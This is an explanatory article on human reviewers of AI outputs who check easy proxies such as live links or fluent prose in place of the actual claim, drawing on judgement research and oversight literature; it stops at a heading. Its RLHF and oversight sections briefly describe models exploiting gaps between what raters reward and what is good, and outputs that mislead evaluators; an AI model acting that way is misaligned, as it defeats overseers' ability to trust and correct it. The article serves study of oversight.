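# When human reviewers of AI outputs check an easy proxy instead of the real claim

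## What it means to check a proxy instead of the claim

In human review of AI outputs, people approve, correct or score what an AI system produces, either to train the system or to decide whether to use its work. Reviewers usually have to judge something hard, such as whether an answer is true, a diagnosis is right or a program is correct. They often check something easier instead, such as whether the answer reads well or names a source, and record the result as a verdict on the harder question.

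Suppose an editor has to approve an AI-written summary of medical research. It includes the claim that a drug halved deaths in a trial, with a link to a journal paper. The editor clicks the link, sees a real paper about that drug, and approves the summary. The property she had to judge, called the *target attribute*, was whether the trial found that the drug halved deaths. She instead judged whether the cited paper exists, which is easier. An easier property judged in place of the target is a *proxy*; psychologists call it the heuristic attribute. To check the claim itself, she would have had to find the results table and compare deaths among patients who took the drug with deaths among those who didn't. The link would open whether the table showed deaths of 4% and 8%, which would support the claim, or showed that the drug halved hospital admissions without changing deaths. It would also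 open if the paper were an editorial about an unfinished trial. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call the effect "legitimacy laundering": retrieved documents lend authority to a conclusion that the cited passages do not support.

Opening the link is a *surface check*, because the result would be much the same whether the claim were true or false. Reading the table is a *diagnostic check*, because the result would probably differ if the claim were false. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Looks Fine to Me*, which concerns people who oversee coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs largely on their own). They write that users can keep doing generic checks without ever producing any "diagnostic evidence".

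### How much a pass is worth

Surface and diagnostic checks differ in degree, and a *likelihood ratio* measures the difference. It is the probability that a right output passes the check, divided by the probability that a wrong output passes. Suppose a system gets 10% of its outputs wrong and a reviewer checks 1,000 of them, 900 right and 100 wrong. If the reviewer opens the link, all 900 right outputs pass, along with 80 of the wrong ones. About 8% of the 980 approved outputs are then wrong, down from 10% before the check. If the reviewer reads the table instead, all 900 right outputs still pass but only 10 of the wrong ones do, so about 1% of the 910 approved outputs are wrong.

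The odds that each output is right start at 9 to 1, and passing a check multiplies them by that check's likelihood ratio. The link check has a ratio of 1/0.8, or 1.25, which raises the odds to 11.25 to 1. The table check has a ratio of 1/0.1, or 10, which raises them to 90 to 1. A check with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however much work it takes. For example, correcting every comma in the summary may take longer than finding the table, but it provides no evidence about the drug.

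A reviewer usually can't make up for weak checks by doing more of them, because the checks rarely fail independently. If they did, ten checks that each pass 80% of wrong outputs would together pass about 11%, close to the figure for a single reading of the table. But a summary with a live link usually also has the right journal name, a plausible number of patients and good grammar, since the system produces all of these with equal ease. A wrong output that passes one such check therefore tends to pass the next.

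A failed surface check can be very informative. In this example, no correct output fails the check, so a dead link proves that the output is wrong, although a live link is almost no evidence that it is right. A reviewer can sensibly reject outputs for dead links without ever approving one because its link works. The chance of error after a check also depends on the starting error rate. If 40% of outputs are wrong, perhaps because the topic is obscure, an output with a live link still has about a 35% chance of being wrong, and one with a matching table has about a 6% chance.

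### Four causes of false acceptance

A *false acceptance* is the approval of a wrong output. False acceptances look the same in the log whatever their cause, but the cause matters because a remedy for one cause often does nothing for another.

The editor may sincerely believe that she checked the claim. This is *attribute substitution*, which means answering a hard question with the answer to an easier one, usually without noticing. In the text of his Nobel lecture, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2018) writes that such people understand the question perfectly well. They "simply fail to notice" that their answer belongs to another question, and once they see the mismatch, they correct the judgement or drop it. One way to test for this is to ask the editor, straight after she approves, how many patients died in each group. If she is surprised to find that she does not know, and goes back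 to the paper, she had substituted an easier question. The remedy is to make her answer the hard question, for instance with a form that has a box for each death count, which she cannot fill in just by checking that the link works.

Another editor knows that he only opened the link. He has forty summaries to check in an hour. Some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described this kind of deliberate offloading, and one called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness; others had recognised a lapse only afterwards. Telling this editor that a link is not a finding would not help, because he already knows it. He checks more carefully when the stakes are higher, and reads the table when he learns that a hospital will act on the summary. The remedy is therefore to reduce the *verification cost*, the time and effort that a diagnostic check takes, or to increase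 what he gains from doing the check. A manager can give him fewer summaries, reward him for errors found, or have the relevant passage appear beside each claim. Sometimes he is right to skip the table. In the example above, reading it catches 70 more errors per 1,000 outputs than opening the link does, so the extra work is worthwhile only if one false acceptance is more than about fourteen times as bad as having to do one reading.

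*Automation bias* is following a machine's recommendation instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. An editor with this bias might read the table, find that it does not seem to fit the summary, and approve the summary anyway because the system is usually right. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes the standard definition from Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers omission errors, where people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, where they wrongly follow the machine's advice. Automation bias overlaps with substitution because the machine's verdict can itself serve as the proxy. Deference differs in that it depends on the source of the verdict. If the editor rejects the same summary when it arrives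 under a junior colleague's name, or when she cannot see the system's recommendation, she was deferring. An obvious countermeasure is *cognitive forcing*, a procedure that makes reviewers think first, for example by recording their own answer before they see the AI's.

Automation bias is hard to prove in a particular case. The European Union's AI Act names it, and according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of the tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the bias has technical, psychological, social and normative causes, and that for many decisions nobody can establish an unbiased outcome to measure it against. The bias is also hard to separate from saving effort. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human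 Oversight*, observe that it is rational to turn attention elsewhere when a system works reliably, and that a long run without bad consequences can then make people careless.

The last cause is a lack of skill or information. For example, the paper may be behind a paywall, or the editor may not be able to tell a halving of the death rate from a halving of some other risk. More time, better pay or a blunter question won't help such a reviewer, but giving him the paper or a colleague who can read it will. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three problems: the relevant information may be missing, the reviewer may overlook it on the screen, or he may see it and misread it. Access to the source solves only the first. A clearer display and alerts help reviewers notice the information, and training, explicit standards and feedback on past decisions help them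 interpret it correctly.

Signal detection theory, the statistics of telling signals from noise, offers a way to separate poor skill from mere readiness to accept. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who correct AI-assisted work. It needs two rates: the hit rate H, the share of errors that a person corrects, and the false-alarm rate FA, the share of true statements that the person wrongly changes. With Φ⁻¹ converting a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, sensitivity and criterion are

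d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)  and  c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(FA)].

A reviewer who corrects 80% of errors and wrongly changes 20% of true statements has a d′ of about 1.7 and a c of 0. A second reviewer, who corrects 50% of errors and wrongly changes 5% of true statements, has a d′ of about 1.6 and a c of 0.8, so he distinguishes errors from true statements about as well as the first but is less inclined to object. A third, who corrects 50% of errors and wrongly changes 50% of true statements, misses as many errors as the second, but her d′ is zero because she is guessing. Urging her to be stricter would make her wrongly change more true statements without making her any better at telling them from errors.

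A reviewer who readily accepts statements is not necessarily making a mistake. The same work gives the best threshold for objecting as the ratio of true statements to errors, multiplied by the importance of leaving a true statement alone and divided by the importance of catching an error. If 10% of statements are errors and the two are equally important, the threshold is 9, so a reviewer should object only when the evidence is at least nine times as likely if the statement is wrong as if it is true. If catching errors is nine times as important as leaving true statements alone, the threshold drops to 1.

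All of these tests require outputs with known faults, and most organisations would have to plant some. In real approvals, the causes of failure are also mixed together. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sort evaluators' failures along similar lines. They consider lapses of time, attention or care, and gaps in what evaluators can see, to be tractable with better methods. They count tasks that remain too hard even with full information, and outputs that mislead the evaluator, as fundamental limits of training on human judgement. Oversight can also fail after a successful check, when a reviewer sees the error but has no authority to reject the output. She needs that authority whatever other help she gets, and Sterz and colleagues list causal power among the conditions of effective oversight.

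### Where people review AI outputs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the process, which starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. *Raters*, the reviewers whose scores are used to train or rank models, compare two or more of its answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer, commonly on a scale of how strongly they prefer one to the other. Developers use these judgements to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts raters' scores as a single number for any text, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly. A proxy can enter at two points, since the rater may judge by one and the reward model is itself a proxy for the rater. Lambert adds that the preferred answer is often not correct,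 only better than the alternative, and that sometimes every answer is wrong. Whether a rater has substituted a proxy therefore depends on the instructions. A rater who picks the more readable answer has done so if she was told to pick the more accurate one, but not if she was told to pick the one she likes better. Developers now use RLHF alongside feedback from other AI models and training on tasks where a program can verify the answer, though leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

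The other setting is approval in use, as when a radiologist goes over the regions an AI tool has marked on a head scan, or a programmer accepts a change to a codebase. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person in the loop, who approves each decision, from a person on the loop, who watches and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. The further people are from individual outputs, the more they have to rely on indicators someone else chose. But approving each output does not guarantee careful review. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, contrasts substantive review, in which the reviewer actively questions evidence and reasoning, with ceremonial sign-off, and warns that overload or fluent output turns substantive review into ceremonial sign-off.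 *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), on AI output in fields where errors are costly, describes two forms this decline takes once the load exceeds capacity, both of which leave throughput looking the same from outside. Reviewers approve or reject in batches with little examination, or they judge by the submitter's affiliation and reputation, which are proxies.

### When a proxy is good enough

Judging by a proxy is often sensible. In Kahneman's example, people judge a mountain's distance by how blurred its outline is, which is reasonable because more distant mountains usually look more blurred. But people who rely on blur overestimate distances on foggy days and underestimate them on clear days, because they keep judging the same way when the relation between blur and distance has changed.

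The value of a check on AI outputs depends on the share of wrong outputs that pass it, and that share depends on the system as much as on the check. Fluent, orderly prose was a fair sign of knowledge when a writer had to understand a subject to produce it, but a language model can write a false paragraph as smoothly as a true one. Citations can lose their value in the same way. Suppose that a system invents references, and half of its wrong summaries carry dead links. Finding a live link then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and lowers a 10% chance of error to about 5%. If the developer connects the system to a search engine so that it writes from real papers, and only 5% of its wrong summaries carry dead links, the ratio falls to about 1.05 and a live link lowers the same 10% chance only to about 9.5%. Retrieval may well reduce the total number of errors, but a live link now barely helps to find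 those that remain, and a reviewer can't detect this change just by opening links.

A proxy is a reasonable guide when somebody has measured how often wrong outputs pass it, using recent work from the same system on the same kind of task, or when wrongly accepting an output is easy to undo. The tests a program passes can be such a proxy, and how good a proxy they are depends on what they cover. A proxy becomes unreliable when the system or the task changes, and RLHF is a regular source of such change because it pushes a model towards whatever its raters reward. Casper and colleagues point out that models can exploit any gap between what is good and what people rate as good. If raters reward a confident tone or a list of citations, wrong answers can acquire those features as easily as right ones.

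## Experiments on how people answer an easier question than the one asked

The idea of attribute substitution comes from experiments in which people solved short puzzles. Kahneman and Frederick (2012), in *Representativeness Revisited*, a chapter first printed in 2002, used it to unite three decades of research on errors of judgement in one model. In that model, people substitute an easier attribute for the target attribute when three conditions hold. First, the target attribute is hard to assess. Second, a related attribute comes to mind easily, usually because people assess it automatically when they read or look at something, as they do with similarity or liking. Third, they don't correct the substitution, which would take slower, more deliberate thought.

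People who answer correctly often think of the answer to the easier question too, but they notice that it belongs to a different question and adjust. People are less likely to adjust when they are under time pressure, doing a second task or even in a good mood, and more likely to if they have training in statistics. Those who do adjust tend to adjust too little, so their final answer stays close to their first impression.

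Experimenters can't observe substitution directly, so they compare the answers of two groups. One group judges the target attribute of some items, and the other judges an easier attribute of the same items. The experimenter picks items for which the two attributes should lead to different answers. If the groups' answers match anyway, the first group was probably judging the easier attribute. An organisation could test its own reviewers this way by planting errors in the most readable summaries in a set, then having some reviewers score the whole set for accuracy and others score it for readability.

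### Tom W. and Linda

Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *On the Psychology of Prediction, No. 4*, an early version of their 1973 paper, studied how people make predictions from descriptions of a person. One description was of Tom W., a fictitious graduate student who was intelligent but uncreative, with a need for order, a dull writing style, a taste for science fiction and little sympathy for other people. One group estimated what share of graduate students were in each of nine fields, and their average estimates ranged from 3% for library science to 20% for humanities and education. A second group ranked the fields by how closely Tom resembled their typical student. A third group, graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying each. The experimenters told this third group that the description was based on personality tests of doubtful validity, taken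 when Tom was at school, so the group had good reason to ignore it and rely on the size of the fields.

Participants judged likelihood by resemblance. The average likelihood rankings correlated 0.98 with the average similarity rankings and −0.63 with the estimated sizes of the fields. Even a reliable description should not have outweighed size so easily. If the description fitted four times as large a share of library science students as of humanities and education students, and the sizes of the two fields were in a ratio of 3 to 20, the odds that Tom was in library science would be 4 × 3/20, or 0.6 to 1. He would still more probably be in humanities and education.

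The 0.98 correlation is between group averages for nine fields. Averages hide differences between individuals, so it does not show that every participant substituted. People can also disagree about how much weight the description deserved. The Linda problem avoids that disagreement because its right answer follows from logic alone. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable than the first. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(B) for any A and B.

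Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, first put the two statements in a list of eight. When 88 students ranked the list by how well Linda resembled a typical member of each class, 85% placed the feminist bank teller above the plain bank teller, which is a reasonable answer about resemblance. Other students ranked the list by probability, and 89% of those with no background in statistics put the two in the same order. Across the list, the average rankings for probability and resemblance correlated at 0.98. Tversky and Kahneman then tried increasingly blunt versions of the problem to make people see the rule.

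| Version of the problem | Participants | Share favouring the feminist bank teller |
|---|---|---|
| Rank eight statements by probability | 88 undergraduates without statistics | 89% |
| Rank eight statements by probability | 32 doctoral students in decision science | 85% |
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement's probability from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
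| The same, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to "bank teller" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for a $10 prize | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement's probability from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

Advanced training made almost no difference when the two statements sat in a longer list, but a large difference when participants rated only those two. The trained students presumably knew the rule in both cases, but few saw that it applied in the long list.

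### Happiness, argument counts and easy reading

People also seem to substitute attributes other than similarity. Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1988), in *Priming and Communication*, asked students how happy they were with their lives in general and how many dates they had had in the last month. The two answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but their correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first. The usual explanation is that the dating question brought up feelings about romance, which students then reported as their happiness with life.

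This study is weaker evidence than Linda. A question about general happiness has no checkable answer. As Strack et al. (1987) point out in *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys*, it also doesn't specify what people should take into account, so they can reasonably draw on different parts of their lives. The effect may also be fragile. A similar study from 1991 asked about one part of life before or after asking about life as a whole. FORRT's *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one failed attempt to repeat it. The difference between the two question orders was q = 0.48 in the original, about the size of a rise in correlation from 0.32 to 0.67, and −0.07 in the replication. A 2005 meta-analysis by Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi found only small and inconsistent effects of earlier questions. A large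 Australian survey also gave little support to a related claim, that people rate their whole lives by the mood the day's weather puts them in. The methods blog Data Colada puts that effect at about zero in 90,000 observations, though it notes that the survey covered ordinary days as well as the days of striking weather that the original study had picked.

Experiments on persuasion come closer to what reviewers do, because participants read a text and decide whether to accept it. Petty and Cacioppo (1984), in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, gave 168 students a text arguing that final-year students should have to take a comprehensive exam. It contained either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak. Some students read that the exam might start soon enough to affect them, and others that it was years away. The number of arguments had more effect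 on students the exam would not affect, while the quality had more effect on those who might have to take it. In a smaller experiment with 46 students, uninvolved readers agreed more with a text of three strong and three weak arguments than with one containing only the three strong ones, but involved readers did not.

Counting arguments takes much less effort than judging them, and the uninvolved students may have known they were skimming. The experiments therefore don't show whether the students substituted an easier question or deliberately saved effort. They do show that the same reader may respond to different properties of a text depending on what is at stake. However, Petty and Cacioppo measured agreement with a policy, and people can agree with a policy for many reasons besides the soundness of a text.

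For judgements of truth, the most studied easy attribute is *processing fluency*, how easily a person reads or understands something. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance would predict, and the hard-to-read ones about as often as chance. Repetition also makes a statement easier to process. Dechêne and colleagues (2010), in *The Truth About the Truth*, combined 51 studies of how repetition affects judged truth and found that people rate statements they have met before as truer than new ones.

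Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, found that repetition led people to rate false statements as more true, even when they could give the right answer if asked directly. For example, someone who knows that a Scotsman's pleated skirt is called a kilt may still find the claim that it is called a sari somewhat more believable on a second reading. Brashier and colleagues (2020), in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, found that repetition no longer made falsehoods more believable when participants had the relevant knowledge and were asked to judge the truth of each statement when they first saw it.

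People also seem to learn how far to trust fluency. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, trained participants on statements where the easily processed ones were usually false. Afterwards, they judged easily processed statements less true. Reviewers might likewise learn to trust fluency less if somebody regularly showed them which fluent outputs had been wrong. However, the experiments varied fluency through colour contrast and repetition, which are crude compared with the style of a well-written answer. Separate evidence covers how raters respond to assertive text.

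### Memory load and time limits

If correcting a substitution takes deliberate thought, people should substitute more when something else occupies their minds. But distracted people may also make more mistakes of every kind. To tell the two effects apart, experimenters add control problems in which the easy answer is also the right one. Suppose people get 90% of the control problems right, and distraction makes them guess on one problem in five. With two answers to choose from, their score on the control problems would fall to 82%. If distraction only makes them rely on the easy attribute, that score should stay near 90%, and they should do worse only on problems where the easy answer is wrong.

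In *Dual Processing in Reasoning*, De Neys (2006) had participants keep a pattern of dots in memory while judging whether arguments with believable or unbelievable conclusions were logically valid. A standard argument of this type is that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but does not follow, since cats also need water and are not flowers. A more complicated pattern lowered participants' scores when belief and logic conflicted but did not change them when the two agreed, as substitution predicts. In a companion paper that year, *Automatic–Heuristic and Executive–Analytic Processing During Reasoning*, De Neys gave people problems like Linda's with a demanding second task. The second task led fewer people to answer correctly and more to judge by resemblance.

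Time limits have a similar effect. Evans and Curtis-Holmes (2005), in *Rapid Responding Increases Belief Bias*, gave one group ten seconds per argument. Compared with people who had unlimited time, this group was influenced more by believability and less by logical validity. Time pressure also affects how people judge technologies. People who like a technology tend to rate its benefits high and its risks low, as though they were answering both questions with how much they like it. Finucane and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, found that this negative correlation became stronger under time pressure, whereas random mistakes would have weakened it.

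So in tasks with a tempting wrong answer, load and haste do more than add random errors. This holds for mild loads and short puzzles, and someone tired or rushed enough will presumably fail the control problems too. Right answers also don't always come from slow correction. In *The Smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) asked people for an immediate answer under a deadline and a memory load, then let them reconsider without either. Many of those who ended up right had been right immediately. Practice had apparently made the correct method as quick for them as the wrong one.

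Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, tested whether slowing people down reduces substitution by having adults think aloud. Some problems described a person, as the Linda problem does. Others were about drawing poker chips, with all the numbers supplied. For instance, a single player wins by drawing a blue chip from a bag in which two of the ten chips are blue, a chance of 0.2. A team of two wins only if both members draw blue, one from the same kind of bag and the other from a bag with eight blue chips out of ten. The team's chance is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, so the single player is the better bet. Thinking aloud reduced errors on the problems about people but made no difference to errors on the chip problems. Extra thought may help most when a person already has a better method, and some of those who got the chip problems wrong may not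 have had one.

### Whether people notice

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The answer is five cents, but most people first think of ten cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. About half of 93 Princeton students got it wrong. People who answer ten cents have apparently dropped the words "more than" and solved an easier problem in which the bat costs $1.

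According to the original model, people who answer an easier question should not notice that anything is wrong. De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013), in *Bats, Balls, and Substitution Sensitivity*, tested this by giving 248 students the standard bat-and-ball problem and a control version that stated one item's price outright. Nearly everyone solved the control version, and about four in five got the standard one wrong. Those who got it wrong were about ten percentage points less confident in that answer than in their control answer. Johnson, Tubau and De Neys (2016), in *The Doubting System 1*, found that confidence still dropped when people had to keep something else in memory while solving the problem, although fewer of them solved it.

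De Neys and his co-authors conclude that people who answer the easier question sense that their answer is questionable. But people may have been surer of their answers to the control problem because it is easier to read and needs only one subtraction. The doubt was also slight, as those who got the standard problem wrong were still more than 80% confident on average. A reviewer that confident would normally approve the output, and programmers who miss defects in code are often highly confident too.

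Even when people have some doubt about a wrong answer, a nudge may not lead them to correct it. Meyer and Frederick (2023), in *The Formation and Revision of Intuitions*, report 59 studies, most of them on the bat-and-ball problem, with more than 72,000 participants in total. They tried many ways of making people reflect. Hints, including a suggestion to consider whether the answer could be five cents, helped some participants, but many still answered ten cents. Many people kept their answer even when Meyer and Frederick showed them the simple arithmetic that contradicts it.

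Tversky and Kahneman had found something similar with the Linda problem. They showed 58 students two written arguments. One was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the other was that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. Of the students, 65% found the second argument more convincing. These results are hard to reconcile with Kahneman's statement that people correct or drop a substituted judgement once they see the mismatch. Some do, but others see the evidence against their answer and don't treat it as decisive. Asking reviewers whether they are sure, or telling them to look again, may therefore work less well than requiring them to work out the answer to the real question.

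### The dispute over Linda

Some psychologists doubt that the Linda answers are errors. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, argues that participants were making sensible inferences about what an odd question meant. In ordinary English "probable" can mean plausible, and a feminist bank teller is the more plausible character. In studies that asked people to paraphrase the problem, between 20% and 50% took "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not a feminist. If the statement is read that way, preferring the longer one breaks no rule of probability. Gigerenzer also agrees with those statisticians who hold that probability applies only to repeated events, in which case the rule would not apply to a single case such as Linda's job.

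When people are asked how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers, instead of being asked to judge probabilities, the error rate falls from about 85% to 20% or less. Gigerenzer argues that resemblance can't explain the fall, because Linda resembles a feminist bank teller just as much under either wording.

Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, reply that judgements of frequency can also be badly biased. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, a detailed account of the exchange, notes that Tversky and Kahneman had themselves discovered the effect of frequencies. In an imagined health survey of 100 men, 65% of participants who estimated percentages made the error of rating a group as larger than one that contains it, compared with 25% of those who estimated numbers of men. Tversky and Kahneman think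 counting helps because it makes people notice that one group is part of the other. To test this, they asked some Stanford students about both bank tellers and feminist bank tellers, and other students about only one of these groups. Of the students asked about both, 64% gave answers consistent with the rule that a group can't be larger than one that contains it. Among the other students, those asked about feminist bank tellers gave higher numbers than those asked about bank tellers.

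Gigerenzer answers that no one in the separate groups contradicted himself. Kahneman and Tversky compare this to saying that a randomised trial can't show that one drug is better than another, because no patient took both. The separate groups are more relevant to reviewing AI outputs, because a reviewer who approves answers one at a time has no second answer to compare that would reveal an inconsistency.

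Ralph Hertwig, who had written with Gigerenzer, and Kahneman designed joint experiments in 2001 to test part of the disagreement, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Hertwig thought people might read "bank tellers and feminists" as the two groups added together, and expected the stricter wording "bank tellers and are feminists" to remove the effect. The results differed between the three experiments. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test with 1,032 people, each of whom saw one wording. On average, they guessed that 9.9 in 100 women like Linda were bank tellers. The average guess was 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists" and 19.6 for the stricter wording, so the ambiguity of "and" does not explain the effect in this version. The poker chip results support this conclusion, since they involve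 no character to interpret. In an earlier study that Marshall and Meins cite, 29% of adults still backed the team when the single player was unlikely to win. That is far below 85%, so the description of Linda and the wording of the question probably account for much of the original rate.

Gigerenzer also complains that "representativeness" is only a label. If people neglect the size of the groups, a researcher can attribute it to representativeness, and if they give size too much weight, to anchoring on the first number they saw. Collins leans towards Kahneman and Tversky on most points but thinks this is Gigerenzer's strongest argument. The replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues also supports Gigerenzer. It included a second character, James, a college dropout from a bohemian family who had learned crafts in Asia. People guessed that 18.4 in 100 men like him were Republicans and that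 15.2 in 100 were Republicans and artists, so they did not make the conjunction error. An account based on resemblance still needs to explain why adding "feminist" raised the estimates for Linda but adding "artist" did not raise them for James.

Other replications give fairly good support to the basic findings. In a preregistered experiment with 623 people, eight of nine problems from Kahneman and Tversky's first paper on representativeness, published in 1972, gave the original result. Feldman (2019), in *Mass Pre-Registered Replications Project of Classic Findings in Judgment and Decision-Making*, counted 23 successes, 3 partial successes, 6 inconclusive results and 7 probable failures among 39 classic findings of many kinds. The 1973 paper that includes the Tom W. problem has not yet had a comparable test. A registered report, a study whose plan referees review before anyone collects data,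 is to repeat all seven of the paper's studies with 800 participants. The *Reply to PCIRR decision letter reviews #609*, the researchers' answer to those referees, contains only simulated placeholder results, so it provides no evidence about the Tom W. problem.

### From puzzles to trained reviewers

Reviewers of AI outputs are often professionals working in their own field, but expertise may not protect them from answering an easier question. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 practising physicians problems like Linda's. In one, a patient had a blood clot in the lung after an operation, and the physicians ranked symptoms by how likely she was to have them. The list included partial paralysis, which is very untypical of the condition, and partial paralysis together with shortness of breath, which is typical. On average, 91% of answers to such problems ranked the pair of symptoms above the untypical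 one alone. Ambiguous wording probably doesn't explain this, since 60 of 62 physicians confirmed they had assumed that a patient with a listed symptom could have others too. When the researchers showed another 24 physicians their own errors, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

Specialists have failed in a similar way, even when the task called for their own methods. At a 1969 meeting of mathematical psychologists, 84 participants, some of whom had written statistics textbooks, answered questions about how far to trust small samples. Kahneman and Frederick report that the participants guessed poorly, although most could have worked out the right answers with a quick calculation. People who know how to do a diagnostic check may still not recognise when to do it.

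The layout of a task can help people see which question they should answer. Alevy and colleagues (2003) auctioned sports cards to traders at a market. Traders who saw only a set of ten cards in good condition bid $4.05 on average, while those who saw only a larger set, with the same ten cards and three worn ones, bid $1.82. They seem to have judged the average card instead of the set's total value. Traders who saw both sets correctly bid more for the larger one, $3.32 compared with $2.89. Very experienced traders who saw a single set also made the error, but to a much smaller degree. Seeing the sets side by side helped because one visibly contained the other. Two AI answers are rarely related so simply, and comparing them side by side may only make it easier to see which one reads better.

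Error rates on these puzzles, such as the 85% failure rate among students on the Linda problem, can't be used to estimate the share of false AI outputs that reviewers accept. Researchers wrote the puzzles so that the easy attribute would point to the wrong answer, but in real work it often points to the right one. The puzzles also supply all the necessary information in a few lines, so a diagnostic check takes a minute's thought. A reviewer may have to find a paper, rerun a program or examine a patient, and may knowingly skip that work.

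Lejarraga and Hertwig point out that a 1967 review of more than 160 experiments judged people to be fairly good intuitive statisticians, seven years before Tversky and Kahneman concluded nearly the opposite. They trace much of the reversal to a change of method. In the older experiments, people typically learned frequencies by seeing many cases one after another, while the later ones described a situation in words and asked for a single answer. Like participants in the older experiments, reviewers see many cases. A radiologist who hears the result of every biopsy could learn which features of a scan to trust, but a rater who scores hundreds of answers without ever finding out which were false lacks that feedback.

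## Why reviewers with little time turn to surface checks

Reviewers often skip a diagnostic check knowingly, because it would cost them more than it would save. A reviewer gains from the check only if the output is wrong, she would otherwise have missed the error, and missing it would have cost her something. The check therefore pays only if

p × Δd × L > c,

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, Δd is the extra chance of catching an error, L is the loss that the reviewer herself bears from a false acceptance, and c is the verification cost. Suppose that 5% of outputs are wrong, that a glance catches 20% of errors and a proper check 80%, and that a false acceptance costs the reviewer an hour of rework. The expected benefit of the proper check is 0.05 × 0.6 × 60, or 1.8 minutes. If it takes ten minutes, she loses about eight minutes every time she does it.

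| What changes | Expected benefit | Cost | Does the check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes | 10 minutes | No |
| The check catches every error | 2.4 minutes | 10 minutes | No |
| 30% of outputs are wrong | 10.8 minutes | 10 minutes | Just |
| A false acceptance costs her six hours | 10.8 minutes | 10 minutes | Just |
| The relevant passage appears beside the claim | 1.8 minutes | 1 minute | Yes |

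Whether a reviewer has reason to check depends largely on who bears the loss from a false acceptance. If a patient or client loses the equivalent of 50 hours, the same check is worth 90 minutes to them, nine times as long as it takes. The reviewer still has reason to skip it, because she bears only an hour of that loss. Her expected loss shrinks further when errors surface late or nobody traces them back to her. For example, a ten-hour penalty that reaches her one time in ten is an expected loss of one hour.

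She also has to estimate p, and she may do so from the errors she has caught. If she only glances, she catches a fifth of the 5% of outputs that are wrong, so she may conclude that only 1% are wrong. The ten-minute check then seems worth about 22 seconds, so relying on surface checks can make diagnostic checks look pointless.

How long it takes to check an AI output depends on what the reviewer already knows. *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes a regional newspaper, Bergens Tidende, where an AI model writes short versions of finished stories and the reporter who wrote each story checks the result. The newspaper's development editor estimates that checking takes from a few seconds to a couple of minutes, while writing the short version by hand takes three to five minutes. A colleague who had not covered the story would first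 have to find out what happened. These are one editor's guesses, and the newspaper helps fund Trattner's research centre, but they fit the idea that a reviewer who already knows the facts can check quickly. About one short version in ten needs a fix.

Design can also change how much time and effort a check takes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, reports that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or contained noticeable inconsistencies. Explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because they make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. General warnings that the AI makes mistakes have weak and mixed effects. They don't indicate which output to doubt, and they don't make checking any faster.

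### A test with mazes

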